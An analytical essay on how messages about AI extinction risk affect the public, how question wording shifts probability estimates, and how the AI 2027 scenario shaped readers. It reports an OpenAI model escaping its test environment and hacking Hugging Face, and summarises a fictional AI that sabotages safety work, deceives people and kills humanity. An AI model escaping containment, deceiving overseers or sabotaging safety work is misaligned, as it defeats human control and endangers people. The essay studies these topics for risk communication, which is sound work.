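Campaigners want to know what will make people sign a petition or write to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction won't do this. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want to mobilise the public on AI risk.

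An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

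This method ranks the 18 messages fairly precisely, since each appeared about 3,500 times. But the study had no control group and didn't compare anyone's views before and after reading. Because respondents had to pick a winner and a loser every time, some theme would have come last even if all six worked well. For example, extinction could finish last even if its messages would persuade 10% of readers to sign a petition and the jobs messages 12%. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also pull down a theme's score. The mental health theme would have had an average score without its message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

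Even the successful jobs theme may have little political effect. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw political action as the answer, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a pessimistic forecast about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

A British trial from March 2026 had a stronger design, but extinction again came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology entrepreneur, describes how Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomised 3,467 adults and measured their willingness to act after reading about harms from AI. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition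 for AI regulation, but the index scores don't show how many people signed after reading about each harm.

The British result also helps interpret the American ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, so jobs beat only the five other themes on their list. Social Change Lab sought $52,750 for experiments of this kind and related research in a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The request lists the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent supporters.

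Focus groups in the United States suggest what might make extinction more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of sessions in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it. The summary omits the client's name and the number of participants, and there was no control group.

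In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details had emerged of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with this story, which most participants had not heard. People who might have dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering began to find them plausible.

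The two scripts also differed in other ways, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to the Hugging Face story. The August version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Still, the story plausibly persuaded people more than the executives did, because people can doubt an executive's opinion or motives, whereas an AI system that has broken out of a test is new evidence about what such systems may do.

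Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, and they rejected the idea that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. They may have been more sceptical if they had just heard about AI's dangers, so the test is weak evidence of how people would respond to such promises alone.

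The most enthusiastic claims come from the smallest test. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, describes a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited online. Each read one of four texts, for about three minutes on average, and then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson reports that 79% became more concerned and about 80% became more supportive of federal regulation.

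Everyone in the pilot read a warning, so there was no unexposed group, and nobody had stated their level of concern beforehand. Asking people how much a text has changed them also risks the demand effect, particularly when some of them are the researcher's friends. Wilson cites an effect size of 0.228 as proof that reading had a moderate impact on concern, but that figure measures how much the four groups differed from one another, and his own test found that those differences could easily be due to chance. If all four texts had alarmed their readers equally, the figure would be zero, even if every reader had become much more concerned.

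### Why a higher risk estimate may not lead to action

The campaigners' tests suggest that existential risk is a poor subject for getting people to act, which is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about it raise one kind of risk rating. How likely people think a danger is and how much they worry about it are only loosely connected. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, yet 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Wilson takes this as a sign that people haven't understood the implications, but a person can believe in a distant danger and have more pressing things to worry about.

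Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The message test did not examine any of these reasons. If avoidance of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as those about extinction, but they did better. The explanation based on personal experience is more convincing, because most people can picture losing a job or a child being harmed.

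Readers may also feel that they can't do anything about the risk. If a woman believes that signing a petition has no chance of changing what AI companies do, raising her estimate of the risk from 2% to 7% gives her no more reason to sign. Johanna Roniger, who tested warnings about AI on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford, found signs of this. A frightening version raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful version increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. The frightening version did have the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so the best tone may depend on what campaigners are asking for.

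Political views also affect whether fear of AI leads to support for regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans saw higher risks than other respondents but were less supportive of AI regulation. In the Engagious groups, conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis. Participants in July supported six such policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A warning about extinction can't do much to raise support for a policy that people already favor, and it may not make them care enough to campaign for it.

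Messages about extinction may not make people angry enough to act. In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Residents can blame the owner of a data centre that raises their electricity bills, and a planning committee can refuse it permission, but it is harder to say who is to blame for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. However, the researchers could not assign people to feel angry. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. If so, making other readers angry would not necessarily have the same effect.

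Extinction warnings may work better on people with the power to act. Since December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians individually about the risk and asked them to support binding regulation in public. By May 2026 it reported 125 supporters from across the parties. The request is specific, easy for a member of parliament to meet, and made in person. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would also have agreed after a briefing about faked videos or job losses.

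## Asking for the risk of extinction in percentages or in odds

A rating scale doesn't show what probability a respondent has in mind when she ticks a 3. Even when respondents are asked for a probability outright, their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about extinction in two ways, their answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

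The institute ran the survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for months. It recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for percentages. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The 5% figure fell between the tournament's medians, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

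The institute then went back to the same group and gave them about ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The medians when the group answered in percentages had been 750,000 and 600,000 times higher, respectively.

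The difference matters for policy. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

### Two changes at once

One explanation is anchoring, which can occur even when the number people have just seen is irrelevant. In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People may start from the number they saw and adjust too little. In a survey, they may also take the numbers they are shown as a hint about which answers are sensible.

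A list that goes down to 1 in 10 million could easily have this effect. But percentages are suggestive too. People mostly see them used for things that might well happen, such as rain or an election victory, and someone who wants to say "very unlikely" can write 1% or 2% without counting zeros. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause extinction, Khan said she had to be an optimist and offered about 15%.

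The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't show which mattered more. It had also asked these people once before, and some may have taken the second request as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A cleaner experiment would assign new respondents at random to four versions of the question. The medians for extinction caused by AI might then look like this, with invented figures in every cell except the top left:

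| | Percentages | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rare-event examples | 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | 1 in 20 million |

Here the change of format lowers the median 20-fold and the examples lower it 20,000-fold, so the examples would account for most of the fall. If odds alone produced answers of 1 in 10 million, the format would account for most of it. A fifth group could see odds with examples of common events, such as rolling a five with a die. If their answers stayed near the bottom of that list, respondents would be taking their numbers from the examples.

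The institute has tried something similar. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they chose the number for its place on the list rather than as an estimate of the probability, so using it in a calculation would be a mistake.

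A few extreme answers can't explain the whole result, because the median in the institute's survey fell to 1 in 15 million, so at least half the respondents gave an answer that low or lower. Extreme answers do help explain a similar result. Psychologists had found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a small group with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

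### Which answer is better?

The examples may have misled people, or they may have helped them understand how large 2% is. Karger tried a similar exercise on Rodriguez during the interview. He asked for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the example made her estimate both higher and more accurate. One person's guess proves little, and there is no record of past extinctions to count, as there is of deaths from stings.

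The lower answers are hard to believe as considered judgements. If the risk stayed constant at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Humans have advantages over other mammals, but they also face the added risk of nuclear war.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason to distrust very small estimates of catastrophe. An expert who calculates such an estimate is giving the risk on the assumption that her argument is sound. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

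P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, so the total risk is about 300 times what the argument implies. Most survey respondents had no such argument in mind, but anyone defending the respondents' figure would need one that was almost certainly right.

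None of this makes 2% correct. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, points out that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Asking about extinction may therefore raise estimates, whatever the format.

Researchers can test which format works better by asking questions with known answers, such as how likely people are to die of a rare cause. Karger described a large experiment of this kind in September 2024, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers for rare events, but the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people. The team does not appear to have published the results since.

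### Would experts' answers fall too?

The tournament's experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. These estimates are much more influential than the public's, so it would be useful to know whether they would also fall sharply if they were asked for in odds. In the 2024 interview, Karger said the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with either group.

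A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the wording would influence them less, and because superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. The tournament data lend this some support. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, so at least some superforecasters gave tiny numbers even when asked for percentages.

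Another commenter replied that a "smaller" effect could still be enormous. Odds and examples might, for instance, lower the superforecasters' median a thousandfold, to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' ten-thousandfold, to about 1 in 330,000. Both drops would be far smaller than the public's. The experts would then no longer be the more worried group, and a widely discussed disagreement would disappear. These reductions are hypothetical, but no experiment rules them out.

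Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who survey AI researchers, also suspect in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that experts are less affected. They note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and infer that further examples of risks would be unlikely to lower those estimates radically. This is weak evidence, because people who already believe that AI is dangerous have more reason to think about the danger, so the correlation may be a selection effect. Thinking about AI for years also doesn't teach people how rare a 1-in-a-million event is.

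A good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But a forecaster can be very good at telling 60% from 80% and still be unable to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented events.

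### When AI researchers expect machines to outperform people

Direct evidence shows that wording affects experts' estimates of larger probabilities. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and gave randomly chosen subgroups different versions of many questions. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, published a reanalysis of the answers in December 2024 and explained its methods in October 2025, but its blog listed no newer edition at the start of 2026. AI has advanced so far since the survey that its forecasts are out of date, but the effects of the wording are still instructive.

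One group of researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another group's combined forecast for every occupation reached 50% only in 2116. Both questions asked about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The 69-year gap is very hard to justify. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do the surgeon's whole job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. A gap also appears in the 2016 edition, for which *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports medians of 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs.

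Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Picturing a difficult case may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

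The format of the question also differed. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and had to supply dates, for example the number of years until there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than humans. The other half received fixed dates and had to supply probabilities, for example the chance that this would happen within 20 years. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers, such as 20 years to the first question and 50% to the second.

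The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years when the survey gave probabilities and asked for dates, and after 34 years when it gave dates and asked for probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same effect in the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found it again in a 2019 survey, where fixing the probabilities shortened timelines by 57%. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore combines the two formats' dates, roughly 2040 and 2057.

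Wording matters less for comparisons over time if it stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the formats, but wording probably doesn't explain it, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

### Four questions about extinction

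The same survey contained four questions about the worst outcomes. The first three in the table were about the extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and each went to a separate group of respondents. Nearly all respondents got the last question.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
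| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity. Terrorists could also use an obedient system to design a virus. The probability of extinction from losing control therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

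The median also doubled partly because people tend to give round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% varied only from about 41% to 51% across the first three questions.

The final question has the lowest mean of the four, even though it covers outcomes short of extinction and assumes that someone builds the technology, both of which should raise the answer. Respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them how much else could happen.

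Anyone who reports these results must also choose between the median and the mean, which differ because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, five people who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the respondents to the first question. A journalist could truthfully write that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, 10% or 16%, and few readers would learn which question or which average the number came from.

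Reports of forecasts sometimes leave out the question that the forecasters answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the expert panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario could have given the same answer while thinking it had almost no chance of winning a majority. After criticism online, the institute corrected the wording in its report.

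Published figures can in turn shape how readers answer. Someone who sees 5%, 20% and 99.99% in the news learns what experts think, but she also learns that people state this risk in percentages. If a researcher then asks for her own estimate and she says 5%, she may have become more worried, or she may have only learned the usual way to express the same vague unease. The researcher could better distinguish these by asking her, before and after she sees the figures, whether she thinks AI is more or less likely to end humanity than some familiar event is to happen. Morris proposes such comparisons for measuring very small probabilities.

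### Whether to give up on p(doom)

Some critics conclude that these numbers do more harm than good. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider them too unreliable to inform policy. Lohn would keep them but add two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The second, plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

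Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die that has three hidden faces. One of the visible faces has a star and the other two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. Lohn argues that most of the faces are hidden with AI.

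To apply this to experts, he divides each expert's judgement into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N). An expert with C at 0.0005 and N at 0.4995 has a p(doom) of 0.1%. Another with the same C but N at only 0.0015 has a p(doom) of 25%. They agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, and their estimates differ 250-fold only because they disagree about how strong the evidence against it is. If they knew this, they could stop arguing about the dangers and discuss the reasons for reassurance.

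The example also shows a weakness. When an expert is almost entirely ignorant, the probability depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the second expert doubled C to 0.001, her p(doom) would rise from 25% to 40%. Nothing suggests that people can estimate such quantities more reliably than they estimate probabilities, and examples of rare events might lower their stated Belief just as they lowered the public's risk estimates. Lohn concedes that the new measures also try to quantify the unknowable and that different ways of combining them can give strange results. He recommends them mainly because experts would have to say how much they don't know. In practice, policymakers would still ask for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

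Defenders of rough numbers reply that people who make decisions about AI rely on probabilities whether or not they state them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The essay argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, there is no alternative to imprecise and contested estimates.

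That shows why decision-makers need some judgement of the risk, but a number that falls 600,000-fold when the question changes is a poor basis for one. Karger defends the estimates more modestly, saying in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that people in policy debates often assume the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big they think it is. Published estimates give them something definite to disagree with, much as surveys of expected inflation do for economists. The numbers don't have to be accurate for that purpose, but people do have to answer the same question in the same format.

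Karger also suggests that people who disagree about the risk by a factor of ten might still agree on policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. The odds experiment could test this with little effort. If respondents who say 2% and respondents who say 1 in 30 million want the same regulation, the format matters much less than you would expect from the gap between their answers.

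## Detailed scenarios such as AI 2027

Most of the experiments above used AI forecasts of at most a few hundred words. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a forecast of about 70 pages. It is a month-by-month story that begins in mid-2025 and has two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has an AI that is better at research than any human, but staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and for two years most people live in luxury without noticing that they have lost control. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen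 biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI and the new systems do what people want, though nobody can be sure of that in advance.

### How the authors wrote it and what they claimed

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described how it was written in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became the lead author. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, sessions of about four hours in which small groups simulate the arrival of AGI. AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists congressional aides, journalists and AI company staff among the participants. The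 blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a great deal to its success.

*AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". In footnotes, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added that they hoped the events would not happen, and that the story showed something like their mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later. The project has explained the difference by supposing that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening and would each delay AI. A story that always follows the most likely course will include none of them, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

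The authors were also less sure of the details than readers might assume. Lifland recalled giving the AI's specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He puts the chance that an AI with goals of its own would kill all humans at under 50%, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. They included a second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

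### What readers said

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the website within weeks and that 166,000 watched one of the video interviews. Many visitors probably left after a few paragraphs, but some readers were influential. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on a *Guardian* story, reports that US Vice President JD Vance brought up the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China, and said he had read it and was worried. Lifland had given so much attention only about a one-in-ten chance. In China, where people can open the website without special software, many posts about the scenario drew few views.

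Several readers have described how the story affected them. A podcast presenter called reading it both exciting and terrifying. A commenter on the project's blog had shared it with friends because it "hit exactly where my head's been at for the past two years". The host of another podcast called it a masterpiece, but he was already more worried about AI than its authors. Lifland believes that the scenario persuaded many people that AGI could come soon, and that some of them now want to work on AI safety. These accounts come from people who chose to read the story and then to talk about it. The blog commenter plainly agreed with it beforehand, and nobody asked Vance for a risk estimate before he read it.

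There is even less evidence on distress. Nobody has published data on how many readers became distressed, how badly or for how long. In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a climate researcher said there seemed to be good evidence that such scenarios can harm people's mental health, and proposed that outside experts, including sceptics, should vouch for them before publication. One of the authors replied that he sympathised, but that his first priority was working out what the future might look like and describing it clearly. He hoped the slowdown ending had helped. He also doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, since it would make the story harder to dismiss.

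The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the authors thank for reviewing *AI 2027*, later dismissed it as fiction. According to *daniel kokotaljo*, a jasmi.news newsletter interview, other critics object to the medium, arguing that the story hides how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable.

### How the dates moved

Readers remembered the year in the title better than the uncertainty around it. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a sceptical engineer complained to Kokotajlo that he had "told everyone there's a year left", or maybe two. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had always given a spread of dates, with medians later than 2027. The engineer replied that many others had also taken the year as a confident forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct this impression.

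In Menon and Zhang's experiment, readers barely reacted to whether a short text gave 2026 or 2060. A date in a title, which every journalist repeats, may be harder to ignore. It also makes later changes of mind look like failures, or like good news. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians for AGI that the two authors held at different times:

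| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 project had pushed back its forecast of human extinction. The project objected that these articles compared its old most likely year with medians from a new model, which made the delay look longer than it was. AI progress did seem to be slower than in the scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes the project's own assessment from February, which put progress at about two-thirds of the expected pace.

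The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The biggest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. By their calculation, that acceleration is five months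 ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

A person who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and nothing since would now expect a date close to the authors' current one, while someone who also read the newspapers the following January might think the authors had abandoned it. Even if the 2027 date proved accurate, that would not justify believing the rest of the scenario, including the biological weapons, but a vivid story makes it easy to accept it all together.

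### Why detail can make an outcome seem likelier

Every detail an author adds to a forecast makes it less likely to come true as written, yet readers often feel that the more detailed version is more probable. They commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman named the fallacy and tested it on professionals in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

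Their participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension for any reason. But the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension.

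Someone who thinks only of an abrupt diplomatic break between the United States and the Soviet Union may struggle to see why it would happen, but it follows naturally from a Soviet invasion of Poland. *AI 2027* contains many such causal links. The theft of OpenBrain's model explains why the Americans feel they can't slow down, and their haste explains why they miss the signs of danger.

A scenario made up of plausible steps can still be improbable. Suppose the race ending requires ten steps, and a reader thinks each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Because each step seems likely, she may conclude that the ending is likely too. But the probability that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even if each step had a 95% chance, the probability would be only about 60%.

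That calculation applies to the story as written, but most people care more about the outcome than the route. If the AI could take over without stealing, spying or any particular weapon, the probabilities of those details shouldn't be multiplied in. Lifland says that by the end of 2027 in the race ending, human defeat is overdetermined: it would happen one way or another. The 11% is then only a lower limit, because it leaves out the other routes to the same outcome.

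Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Success at one stage should have raised the estimates for later stages, because whatever carried him through the first would help him through the next. Without that adjustment, someone can make almost any forecast look improbable by dividing it into more steps.

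### Imagining and explaining

The Istanbul forecasters saw only a sentence, but other psychologists asked people to spend time imagining an outcome, which is closer to reading a long scenario. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the US presidential election, shortly before the 1976 vote. The students learned nothing new about the candidates, but each group then thought its own candidate more likely to win than the other group did. A second experiment gave a similar result, again without new information, when students imagined a good or a bad season for their university's football team.

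Explaining an outcome also makes it seem more likely. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or join the Peace Corps. Participants rated the event they had explained as more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Labelling *AI 2027* as one possible future therefore won't necessarily stop it from affecting readers' estimates.

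In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. In a test of behaviour, canvassers told some homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, about the benefits of cable television, and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits in their own homes. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. This effect on behaviour was larger than that of any AI message in the experiments above, but subscribing to cable is easy and pleasant, and someone who has just imagined her own extinction has no comparable step to take.

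Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true. They then interpret evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that supports it, so they consider other possibilities less. If so, the effect should weaken when people also explain the opposite outcome, as several of the studies he reviewed found.

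Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, came to think they were more likely to catch it. Those who read about an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system found the disease hard to imagine, and came to think they were less likely to catch it. A skilled writer can therefore raise a reader's estimate of a risk by making a strange event easy to picture, and Alexander's rewriting did this well. The AI 2027 team struggled to write a slowdown ending in which humanity had more than a few months to make AI safe, and readers may also find that ending harder to believe than the other one.

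### When a story corrects an oversight

The Istanbul result also has an interpretation more favorable to scenarios. The two groups' answers were inconsistent, but the data don't show which group was wrong. The invasion story may have misled people into saying 0.47%. Or the people who said 0.14% may not have thought of an invasion, in which case the story reminded the other group of a real danger.

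Tversky and Koehler developed the second idea in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves, by how much support comes to mind for each description. If s(A) is the support for one outcome and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out the ways an event could happen, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually makes people judge it more likely, because they don't think of all those ways by themselves. "Extinction caused by AI" is a packed description, and *AI 2027* unpacks one part of it.

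One of their studies shows that unpacking can lead people towards the truth or away from it. Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes:

| Cause of death | One general category | Sum of three specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% |

The specific categories were heart disease, cancer and other natural causes for natural deaths, and accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes for unnatural deaths. More than 90% of American deaths were natural, so unpacking corrected the estimate for natural deaths but made the estimate for unnatural deaths, which was already too high, much worse.

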